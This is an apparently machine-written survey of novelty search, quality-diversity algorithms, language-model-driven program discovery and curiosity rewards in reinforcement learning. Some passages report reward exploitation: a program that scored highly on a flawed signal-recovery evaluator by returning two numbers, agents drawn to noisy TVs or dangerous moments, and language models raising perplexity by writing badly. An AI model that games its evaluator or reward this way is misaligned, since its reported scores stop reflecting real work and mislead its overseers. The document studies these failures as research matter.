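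Choosing how to describe a robot's behavior is easy for anyone who knows where the goal is. It is much harder without that knowledge, and can be hard even in a maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared describing behavior by the robot's end point with describing it by the robot's position at eight moments. Using the end point alone worked better in the medium maze, made no difference in the hard maze and worked much worse in a star-shaped maze with narrow corridors. They could only speculate about the reason, and concluded that finding a good description may in general be as difficult as solving the problem.

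Lehman and Stanley have evidence that novelty search can work with quite different descriptions of a robot's behavior. In the hard maze, recording the robot's position 200 times per trial, which gives a description of 400 numbers, did not significantly reduce performance. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all end points within a square as identical. The worst grid, with only 16 squares, took about three times as many trials as the original description but still usually led to a solution. However, when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places then looked the same.

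The length of the description probably matters less than how much the behaviours vary. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) had groups of simulated robots learn to gather in one place, and described each group's behaviour with 50 numbers. The behaviours that novelty search produced differed much less than random lists of 50 numbers would, so there was far less to explore than the length suggested. Kistemaker and Whiteson offer a similar explanation for the hard maze, where the robot's earlier positions were highly correlated with its final one.

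Some researchers have tried to take the choice of how to describe behaviour away from the designer, or at least to make it more systematic. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) builds descriptions from a standard set of features, and found that novelty search then explored more evenly than a search by score, which typically stayed in a narrow region. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) has the program learn the description, though somebody still decides what it learns from. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a formal treatment, argues that novelty search is best seen as a family of methods, one for each way of describing behaviour, and that its results depend on the beliefs of the person who picks the description.

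I think this objection refutes the claim that novelty search works without any knowledge of the goal. Novelty search can still be useful, because knowing which features of behaviour matter requires much less knowledge than knowing which direction to search in. Kistemaker and Whiteson make this point themselves and count it as an advantage over designing a better objective.

### Whether novelty is just another objective

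Some critics reply that maximising novelty is still maximising something. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective, in the usual sense, describes a region of the search space where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no region and depends on what the search has already found. For example, the novelty score of the robot at (4,4) fell from 3.2 to 0.7 as soon as the archive contained its end point.

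This settles the question of terminology, but the critics have a point about substance. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, and a search can find novelty without finding stepping stones, as happened with the robots outside the unenclosed maze. Dropping the objective keeps a search from being misled about where the goal is, but the search can still favor differences that aren't worth having.

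One remedy is to assign zero novelty to candidates that fail a minimal requirement. In the unenclosed maze, for example, any robot that leaves could score zero. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that Lehman and Stanley sped up novelty search this way, using knowledge of the task to shrink the space of behaviours. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) acknowledges that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and combines it with human judgment and an objective.

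### Splitting the objective into parts

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, accept that a single objective can be deceptive but argue that the solution is to use more objectives. In their version of the deceptive maze, a robot earns a reward at every step for progress towards the exit. They divide the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and total the rewards separately for each region instead of adding them all together.

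They then choose parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, the program puts the objectives in a random order, keeps only the candidates that are best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the objectives run out. A robot that retreats from the exit and then makes good progress in a far corner may have a poor total score, but it will become a parent whenever that corner comes first in the order and no other robot does better there.

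The search solved the maze with several objectives but not with one. With several, it also found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. Boldi and colleagues got similar results on the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. The problem is deceptive because a tour that misses a single square may look nothing like a complete one. Their method found longer tours than MAP-Elites when it used 16 or 64 objectives.

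Boldi and colleagues ran each method only ten times and did not compare theirs with novelty search. Dividing the maze into regions also uses the robot's location, which critics object to in novelty search. But when Boldi and colleagues divided each trial by time instead, with separate totals for, say, the first and last quarters, the method worked about as well in the deceptive maze, so information about location isn't always necessary.

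Their result supports Lehman and Stanley's diagnosis, since the single objective did fail. But it undermines their prescription to reward novelty, because another search succeeded without doing so. The successful methods all keep candidates that score badly overall, and novelty is only one possible reason to keep them.

### What "often outperforms" can mean

Lehman and Stanley wrote in 2011 that searching without regard to the objective can "often outperform" searching for it. This was a fair summary of the published experiments, but researchers had mostly chosen tasks where they expected the objective to mislead. The claim cannot be true of all possible problems, and Lehman and Stanley cite a theorem by Wolpert and Macready as showing that no method can deal with deception in general. The only result that resembles a random sample comes from the 360 mazes, and that sample includes no other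 kind of problem.

Later work still relies on similar experiments. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses the deceptive maze as its representative benchmark, but it drops the objective altogether, so it does not test whether novelty search outperforms searching for an objective. *BEACON* (2024) does make that comparison, and with a more capable rival. It combines novelty search with ideas from Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model learned from past trials guides the choice of the next one. The rival, expected improvement, uses such a model to look for the largest gain in reward. In a maze with a deliberately deceptive reward, BEACON was the only method that succeeded in every repetition, and it also beat the older forms of novelty search.

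The advantage of novelty search therefore looks real but conditional. It requires a misleading objective, a description of behaviour that separates the useful candidates from the others, and something in the task, like the walls of a maze, that keeps the search from producing behaviours that are new but worthless. It also requires quick trials. Successful runs in the hard maze took 35,109 trials on average, which takes little time in a simple simulation but would take four months at the pace of Karpathy's agent, about twelve experiments an hour.

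## Archives that reward both quality and difference

Novelty search works only if something keeps worthless behaviours from counting as new, and the obvious choice is the score that novelty search discarded. Several later methods bring the score back but use it only to compare candidates of the same kind, so a good candidate can't displace one of a different kind. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, group these as quality-diversity methods, which search for a large collection of solutions that are both good and different from each other.

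Lehman and Stanley proposed the first method of this kind, novelty search with local competition, in 2011, while evolving virtual creatures. If every creature competes on speed, slow body types die out, even when some individuals are excellent for their type. They therefore counted how many of the 15 most similar creatures each one was faster than, and used this count and novelty as the two goals of the search.

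A minimal criterion is a blunter way to limit the score's influence. Any candidate that passes a threshold may reproduce, and exceeding the threshold brings no further advantage. The rule that gives zero novelty to robots that leave the maze is an example. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley built a search that relied almost entirely on minimal criteria. They evolved mazes and robots together, letting robots reproduce once they had solved a maze and mazes reproduce once a robot had solved them. The mazes grew more complicated even though the search did not reward complexity.

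### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the most popular quality-diversity algorithm, which is also the simplest. The user chooses a way to score solutions and a few features in which they may usefully differ, such as a robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature into ranges to form a grid, then looks for the best solution in every cell.

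```
start with an empty grid
repeat for a fixed number of trials:
    in the first G trials, make a random candidate
    afterwards, pick a filled cell at random
        and make an altered copy of its occupant
    measure the new candidate's features and score
    if its cell is empty, or the occupant scores lower:
        put the new candidate in the cell
return the grid
```

As an invented example, suppose the grid has three heights and two weights, the score is speed in metres per second, and *G* is 3.

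| Trial | Parent | Height and weight | Speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | short, light | 1.0 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | random | short, light | 1.4 | replaces robot 1 |
| 3 | random | tall, heavy | 0.3 | fills an empty cell |
| 4 | robot 2 | medium, light | 0.6 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | robot 3 | tall, heavy | 0.2 | discarded |
| 6 | robot 4 | tall, light | 1.9 | fills an empty cell |
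| 7 | robot 6 | medium, light | 1.1 | replaces robot 4 |

Robot 6 is the fastest. Its parent, robot 4, was less than half as fast as robot 2, so a hill climber starting from robot 2 would have discarded it. MAP-Elites kept robot 4 because it was the first medium-sized, light robot. Robot 7 then improved a cell the search had already passed through, which a hill climber would have had no reason to revisit.

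Researchers usually judge such a grid by its best score (here 1.9), the number of filled cells (four of six) and the sum of all the scores (4.7). Some cells may stay empty because nothing can fill them. For example, a robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible.

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The features were a network's total connection cost and how modular it was. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on every measure, including the score of the single best network, which was the ordinary algorithm's only objective. Mouret and Clune attribute this result to deception in the task. Most of the best networks had parents in nearby cells, but the complete lineages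 of four randomly chosen ones passed through many distant regions of the grid. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

The user of MAP-Elites still has to choose the features, so the objection to novelty search's behaviour characterisation applies to it too. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) says the main difficulty is dividing the feature space into cells, because the right division depends heavily on the problem. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, add that a grid works badly when the features have no upper limit, when there are many of them, or when the reachable combinations form an awkward shape. A grid also fixes the number of kinds of solution in advance, so once every cell is full, MAP-Elites can only replace existing solutions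 with better ones.

### Going back, and changing the course

Mouret and Clune's grid stores finished designs. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, described in *Nature* in 2021, stores places and the routes to them. They built it for video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must perform a long series of precise moves before earning any points. The program shrinks each screen to a coarse picture and treats each distinct picture as a cell. It then repeats four steps:

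1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Store any new cell, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or earns more points.

The second step addresses a common failure, in which an agent that adds random moves throughout a game usually dies before it gets back to the furthest point it has reached. Go-Explore far exceeded earlier results on Montezuma's Revenge and scored points in Pitfall, where earlier programs that learned without human demonstrations had scored none. In its simplest version, it returned to a cell by reloading a saved state of the game, and a second phase then used the stored routes to train a player that could cope with chance variation. Reloading is easy for games and for software, where every earlier version of a program can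 be restored exactly, but it is rarely possible in a wet laboratory.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, also varies the task. It maintains a set of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, each paired with a walker that trains on it. Periodically it alters a course, with changes such as wider gaps or higher stumps. It admits the new course only if it meets a minimal criterion, that it be neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it already has. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better there.

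These transfers provided stepping stones. On flat ground, one walker had learned to shuffle along on a knee. A copy that moved to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when it returned to flat ground it outperformed the original. The researchers also trained new walkers directly on hard courses that POET had solved, using the same optimiser, and these walkers generally got stuck. As in the Picbreeder experiment, a weakness of this comparison is that the open-ended search had already reached the targets, but here neither method used human judgment.

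### When an archive provably helps

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, asked whether MAP-Elites can be proved to find a better single solution. They compared it with a plain evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of fixed size and replaces the worst member whenever a new candidate beats it. Both algorithms hold the same number of candidates, start with random ones and alter a candidate by flipping each of its *n* bits with probability 1/*n*. They differ only in which existing candidate a new one must beat.

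One of their problems can be pictured as choosing at most *k* of *n* possible sites for radio masts to cover as much ground as possible. The grid has a cell for each number of masts. The main guarantee assumes that adding a mast never reduces coverage, and that a mast adds less the more masts are already standing. Under these assumptions, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage in an expected number of trials that grows no faster than *n*²(log *n* + *k*). If the second assumption holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens to 1 − *e*^(−γ), where γ measures how nearly it holds on a scale from 0 to 1.

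The proof follows the search down the grid and up again:

1. The search sheds masts one at a time until it has filled the cell for zero masts. Each smaller number has its own cell, so no better-covered design can push these poor ones out.
2. From a design with *i* masts, some single addition closes at least 1/*k* of the gap to the best possible coverage. In each trial, the chance of picking that design and making exactly that change is at least 1/(*en*(*n* + 1)).
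3. After *k* such additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original, which is less than 1/*e*.

With 100 sites and 10 masts, the bound comes to about 417,000 trials on average. There are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 of the 100 sites.

For the plain algorithm, Qian and colleagues built a case with two groups of sites. The best design uses all of the smaller group. The same number of masts from the larger group covers about half as much, but this design is a trap because a search holding it must exchange many masts at once to gain anything. They prove that the plain algorithm needs exponential time on average to escape. In the proof, one random starting design is the trap, all the others use too many masts, and the algorithm then copies the trap until it fills the population. With 100 sites, that exact sequence has less than one chance in 10⁸⁰. It dominates the average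 for large *n* only because escape takes so long. The theorem does not show how the plain algorithm performs in a typical run.

The proof gives a second reason for caution, because it works by showing that MAP-Elites can imitate the greedy algorithm, which adds whichever mast helps most at each step. That algorithm has the same 63% guarantee and would need 955 trials in the example. It follows only the score, but it makes the right kind of move. Altenberg's crossover result also suggested that the kind of move matters.

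Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for covering a set of items at the lowest cost, with a cell for each number of items covered. They also report that other researchers proved that MAP-Elites solves the knapsack problem with a carefully designed two-dimensional grid, and finds the lowest-cost network connecting a set of points when the grid sorts candidates by their number of separate pieces. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) studies shortest paths, with a cell for each pair of points. In all of these problems, a good large solution is a small extension of a good smaller one, and the grid sorts solutions by that kind of size. The archive helps because its designer knew what kind of solution could serve as a stepping stone, though not which ones would matter.

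### Language models as the source of variation

Recent discovery systems replace random mutation with a language model and keep the rest of the design. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, searches for programs that construct mathematical objects. A person writes an evaluator and the outline of a program, and the model rewrites the key function using a few earlier versions as examples. The system divides the programs into islands, populations that develop separately, and periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts them with programs from the better half. Separating the populations preserves variety without anyone having to specify features. FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set, a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line, that has 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

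AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, edits whole programs and combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known answer on roughly a fifth of more than fifty open problems in mathematics. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Google also used AlphaEvolve on a scheduling rule for its data centres.

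Before AlphaEvolve's search could start, people had to supply a starting program, mark the parts that the system could change, and provide an evaluator that runs a candidate and returns numbers without human help. For a geometrical record, the evaluator needs only to check that a construction is legal and measure it. Matrix multiplication was harder because most attempts at a record fail. The evaluator therefore reported both the fewest multiplications a program achieved and how often it achieved them from different random starts, so that more reliable programs scored higher. The team designed this score so that the search could improve it gradually, whereas a bare theorem offers no such measure of progress. In Google DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did much worse when it always restarted from the initial program. This result supports building on earlier attempts, but it doesn't show how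 much the islands and the grid contributed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of working versions, picks parents with a preference for those that score well and have few offspring, and tests each child on programming problems. It went from solving 20% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, to solving 50%. To test whether the archive mattered, the group removed it and always modified the latest version. That system ended only a few percentage points above where it had started.

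This is a large effect, but the ablation removes both the ability to return to the best version and the ability to build on other earlier versions. A search that must build on its latest version can't undo a bad change, and in this system a bad change also damages the agent that makes the next one. An ordinary hill climber such as Karpathy's loop would return to its best version. The result is good evidence that being able to go back helps. Testing whether it helps to go back to versions other than the best would require a comparison with a loop that always starts from the best one.

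### Does hand-built diversity still pay?

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, made that comparison for program search. Their baseline always prompts the model for several revisions of the best program so far. They added one component at a time until they had OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve that uses islands and a MAP-Elites grid. A second series led towards a tree search. This gave 30 configurations, which they ran with four open models on three mathematical problems, using over 3.1 million model outputs.

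No recipe was reliably better than the baseline. The best one built on a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time and on the best program otherwise. In 91% of comparisons with resampled baseline results, it won on most of the 12 combinations of model and problem. Its *p*-value was 0.023 before correcting for the number of recipes tested and 0.678 after. The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last, winning about 3% of comparisons. Spreading the budget over several recipes and dropping weak runs early raised the average score slightly, from 84.35% for the baseline to 85.75%.

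Each run had only 160 to 1,600 trials, far fewer than novelty search needed in the hard maze. A search that divides 160 trials among islands may never get far on any of them. The models were also small by current standards, at 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The study therefore undermines the idea that a grid and islands are a good default, but doesn't show how well they would work in a long run with a strong model.

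Farahbakhsh and colleagues (October 2026) instead let the model run the search. In their system, AgentDiscover, a coding agent decides which earlier attempts to look at, runs its own experiments and submits programs to an evaluator it can't alter. A database records every attempt and the idea behind it. With one query, the agent can get the best program under each idea, which is equivalent to a MAP-Elites grid, but it doesn't have to. One test was to reduce the number of cycles a program takes on a simulated processor. Each system used the same model, Claude Opus 5.

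| System | What decides which attempts to build on | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | a fixed rule with islands and a grid | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | a fixed rule with a filter for novelty | 1,344 | 1,187 |
| EvoX | a rule that the system revises during the run | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | the agent | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | the agent | 1,016 | 960 |

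AgentDiscover also matched or beat every rival on eleven standard optimisation tasks, and its programs would have come first in seven past programming contests. These results seem to count against hand-built diversity, but giving the agent control can't be the whole explanation, because CORAL's agent also ran its own search and lost to EvoX's rule at both budgets. Another difference is that AgentDiscover's agent can test ideas before submitting a program, whereas OpenEvolve's model writes one in one go. Every figure in the table comes from a single run, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which search strategies their agents used.

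They also kept some designed variety. Their instructions tell the agent to change ideas when its scores level off. When a session stalls or becomes expensive, the system replaces the agent with a fresh one that sees the database but not its predecessor's reasoning, because a long session tends to anchor an agent to its early ideas. After more than five candidates without progress, a fresh start raised both the chance of an improvement and its size. Agents often chose when to stop, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it fits the known tendency of searches to get stuck in local optima. Running four agents in parallel saved time but brought no clear gain for the same money. This evidence suggests that a strong model benefits from a complete record and an occasional fresh start, and there is little sign that it needs someone to define the archive's grid.

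### Different answers to the same question

AgentDiscover also shows that variety cannot fix a flawed evaluator. One task was to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The original evaluator didn't check the length of the output, and a program that returned just two numbers scored 0.926. Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed this but kept the formula so that scores would stay comparable with earlier work. The formula rewards smoothness, and the true signal is not perfectly smooth, so it scores 0.727. All five systems scored higher than that under the corrected evaluator, between 0.729 and 0.795.

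A bigger archive would not have helped, because the same formula would pick the winner in each cell even if the grid held a thousand kinds of filter. MAP-Elites, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AgentDiscover all preserve variety in solutions, but the evaluator, which defines the question, stays as somebody wrote it. An archive can get a search out of a local optimum of the score, but it cannot detect that the score is wrong or that a neighbouring problem is more interesting.

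To produce varied questions, an archive has to store problems. POET does this on a small scale, although its courses all come from one family and it judges every walker in the same way. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to the questions used to train a language model, altering stored questions to produce new ones that are hard but solvable. Each cell keeps its highest-scoring question, so the method needs a formula for what makes a question good. "Hard but solvable" is a sensible formula for training material, and a program can estimate it by letting the model try the question. There is no agreed formula for research questions, which is also a problem for agents that revise their own goals.

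## Curiosity rewards and the noisy-TV problem

MAP-Elites and its successors need a score for every candidate, but many tasks give one only after an attempt succeeds. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. Without a reward, the agent has nothing to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

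A common remedy is a curiosity reward, which the agent gives itself for surprise or learning, regardless of any outside task. At each step the agent receives *r* = *e* + β*i*, where *e* is the outside reward, *i* is the curiosity reward and β is a weight. This is similar to novelty search, except that novelty search scores a whole trial once it is over, while a curiosity reward arrives at every step and shapes what a single agent learns.

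### Six formulas

The simplest formula counts visits. If the agent has been in a state *N* times, it receives 1/*N* or 1/√*N* for going there again. This works in a small grid, but in a video game nearly every screen differs from the others by a few pixels, so almost every count would be one. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model that estimates how probable each screen is, and compare its estimate before (ρ) and after (ρ′) it learns from the screen. If these estimates behaved like true frequencies, *N*/*t* and (*N* + 1)/(*t* + 1) after *t* screens, then

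*N* = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

A screen whose estimate rises from 0.0200 to 0.0297 therefore counts as seen about twice, even if the agent has seen only similar screens.

Prediction error is the most direct measure of surprise. The agent trains a model *f* to predict what follows when it takes action *a* in state *s*, and its reward is the size of the mistake,

*i* = ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − φ(*s*′)‖²,

where *s*′ is what actually followed and φ turns it into a shorter list of features. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). As the model improves, familiar places pay less and the agent moves on. The choice of features matters because irrelevant details can dominate an error measured in raw pixels. Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised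 Prediction* (2017), learned φ by training a network to work out from two successive observations which action the agent had taken. Such a network has little reason to keep details that the agent's actions don't affect.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) set up a network *g* with fixed random weights and train a second network *ĝ* to copy its output on the screens the agent has seen. The reward is the copying error, ‖*ĝ*(*s*′) − *g*(*s*′)‖², which doesn't involve predicting the future. The outputs of *g* are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same screen, and *ĝ* copies them less accurately on screens unlike those it has trained on.

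Ensemble disagreement uses several models of the world, and the reward is the variance of their predictions, Var*ₖ*[*fₖ*(*s*, *a*)]. The predictions differ where data are scarce but converge as data accumulate, even for a random event, because all the models learn the same average.

Information gain measures how far new data *D* shift the agent's beliefs about the parameters θ of its model:

*i* = KL(*p*(θ | *D*) ‖ *p*(θ)).

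KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to open a door or not. Pulling the lever and watching the door settles the question and earns the agent a reward of one bit. Tossing a coin that the agent already knows to be fair earns no reward, even though the agent can't predict how it will land.

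The sixth formula, learning progress, is the fall in prediction error, *i* = *E*(before) − *E*(after). Schmidhuber adopted it in a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), after recognising that an agent rewarded for errors will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He tested the new reward in a 100-state world whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

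Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot can appear to make progress just by switching activities. If its error averages 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it follows them with its camera, switching from gripping to following registers as progress of 0.6, although the robot has learned nothing. Comparing errors only between similar situations avoids this. Rewarded for progress measured this way, a robot on a baby's play mat began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

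### A screen with ten channels

Suppose an agent can look at a television that shows one of ten channels at random, or walk down a corridor it has never seen. Its model predicts the wrong channel 90% of the time, and more watching won't change that. Its error in the corridor also starts at 90% but halves with each visit.

| Earlier visits to each | Error at the screen | Error in the corridor | Progress at the screen | Progress in the corridor |
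|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.1125 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction error has no preference at first, because the screen and the corridor both give a reward of 0.90. After one visit to each, the screen still gives 0.90 but the corridor gives only 0.45, so the agent goes back to the screen and stays there. Repeated visits to the corridor could never give it more than 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.80 in total, which it gets from two looks at the screen. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward at the screen. It keeps walking the corridor until it can make faster progress somewhere else, and then goes there.

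This is the noisy-TV problem. The other four formulas avoid it with this particular television because their bonuses shrink as the agent keeps watching. After 1,000 looks the agent has seen each of the ten channels about 100 times, so a bonus of 1/√*N* has fallen to about 0.1. A random-distillation network learns the ten pictures, the models in an ensemble all come to predict that every channel is equally likely, and the information gain falls towards zero.

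A television that shows a new random picture every time is a harder case. Each picture counts as a first visit, and the copy in random network distillation has never trained on it. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. Random network distillation still gave its highest rewards for watching.

Rewarding learning progress also has a weakness, because the agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of looks. Suppose it compares its error rate over ten looks at the screen with its rate over the next ten. The true difference is zero, but the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is more than the real progress available in the corridor after three visits. If the agent counted improvements and ignored setbacks, it would receive an average reward of about 0.05 per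 comparison without learning anything. Longer comparisons reduce the error but take more time.

### Games, a maze and Montezuma's Revenge

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (August 2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor an end-of-game signal, which was withheld because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. They still outscored a random player in 70% of the Atari games when φ was a random network, and in 75% when φ used Pathak's action-based features. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and so harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall. When the researchers had a curious agent play both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so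 long that they broke the game's emulator.

In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents didn't even beat a random player. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents succeeded in other games partly because designers lay out games so that players who look for new things also make progress. If so, results from games overstate how well curiosity would work in a field like chemistry, where nobody has arranged for each surprise to lead to the next useful result.

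The group also built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents that relied on this reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

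Two months later, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The average human scores 4,753, and the best earlier method of its kind had scored 3,700. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a curiosity reward and 400 with a reward for mispredicting the next screen. Burda and colleagues found that this last agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random, so an agent in a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and its errors kept earning it rewards, as they would in front of a noisy TV.

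The method did less well in Pitfall, where it earned no points, and in Private Eye, where it scored 8,666, well below an earlier method's 15,806. Even in Montezuma's Revenge it only occasionally finished the first level, which requires the player to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones. Burda and colleagues concluded that their reward handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not long-term plans.

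Go-Explore has since far exceeded these scores, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Agent57 still uses random network distillation for part of its exploration, along with a memory of what it has already seen in the current game.

### What each cure costs

Pathak's action-based features were an early defence, since a network that keeps only what the agent can affect should filter out a television across the room. They fail when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions but is still random.

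Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), try to separate irreducible noise from ignorance. Their model predicts both the next observation and the variance Σ it expects around that prediction, and the reward is

*i* = ‖*s*′ − *f*(*s*, *a*)‖² − λΣ(*s*, *a*),

where λ is a weight. Once the model has learned that an error of 0.90 is normal at the screen, the two terms cancel. Until then, the screen still pays.

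What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require exact knowledge of the wall and the robot's body. A method that subtracts noise would learn to ignore the wall, which is sensible for this robot. But a researcher who treated all unexplained scatter in data as irreducible would miss cases where an unmeasured variable caused it.

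In 2022 Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed hindsight representations. After each step, an extra network summarises the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen, and the model receives this summary before making its prediction. If the summary includes the channel number, the model can predict the picture, so the error disappears. But if the summary also described the corridor, the corridor would look predictable on the first visit and the agent would have no reason to explore it. The method therefore needs further training to keep the summary independent of anything the agent could have known beforehand.

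Learning-progress monitoring is a more recent remedy. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train one network to predict the next observation and a second to predict how wrong the first was before its latest update. The reward is the second network's estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero and is otherwise at least a fixed positive multiple of it. The theorem sets no upper limit, so it doesn't rule out a large reward for a small gain.

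They tested the method on MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the car reached. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Curiosity reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
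| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The action-based features lost the most performance, as expected when the agent controls the source of the noise. Learning-progress monitoring lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain because each figure averages only five runs and its results had a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Without noise, it reached clearly fewer cells than the ensemble. A plausible reason is that when nothing is random, prediction error is already a good measure of what the agent has not learned, whereas progress is a difference between two errors that the agent has to estimate. In a three-dimensional maze, learning-progress monitoring led in both noisy versions, but another method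 again did slightly better without noise.

The ensemble needs more computing power because it trains several models where the others train one or two. Information gain is even more demanding because it requires a probability distribution over all the model's parameters, which researchers can only approximate for a large network. Hou and colleagues also report that their agent made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation, so part of the benefit may be faster learning.

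### Exploiting the reward for the unknown

A rule for seeking the unknown is itself an objective, and an agent can raise its score on that objective without learning anything useful. Removing randomness from the formula doesn't completely solve this. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their random-distillation agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. They suggest that these moments continue to look new because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

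A similar problem arises with language models. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems tends to make a model's answers increasingly similar, so some groups add a reward for variety. *CDE* (2025) bases this reward partly on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model's words were according to its own predictions. A perplexity of ten means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. A model can raise its perplexity by writing badly, much as an agent can raise its prediction error by watching a noisy TV, so *CDE* caps the bonus at a fraction of the reward for a correct answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps to which the model assigned low probability, with a penalty to stop a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the total.

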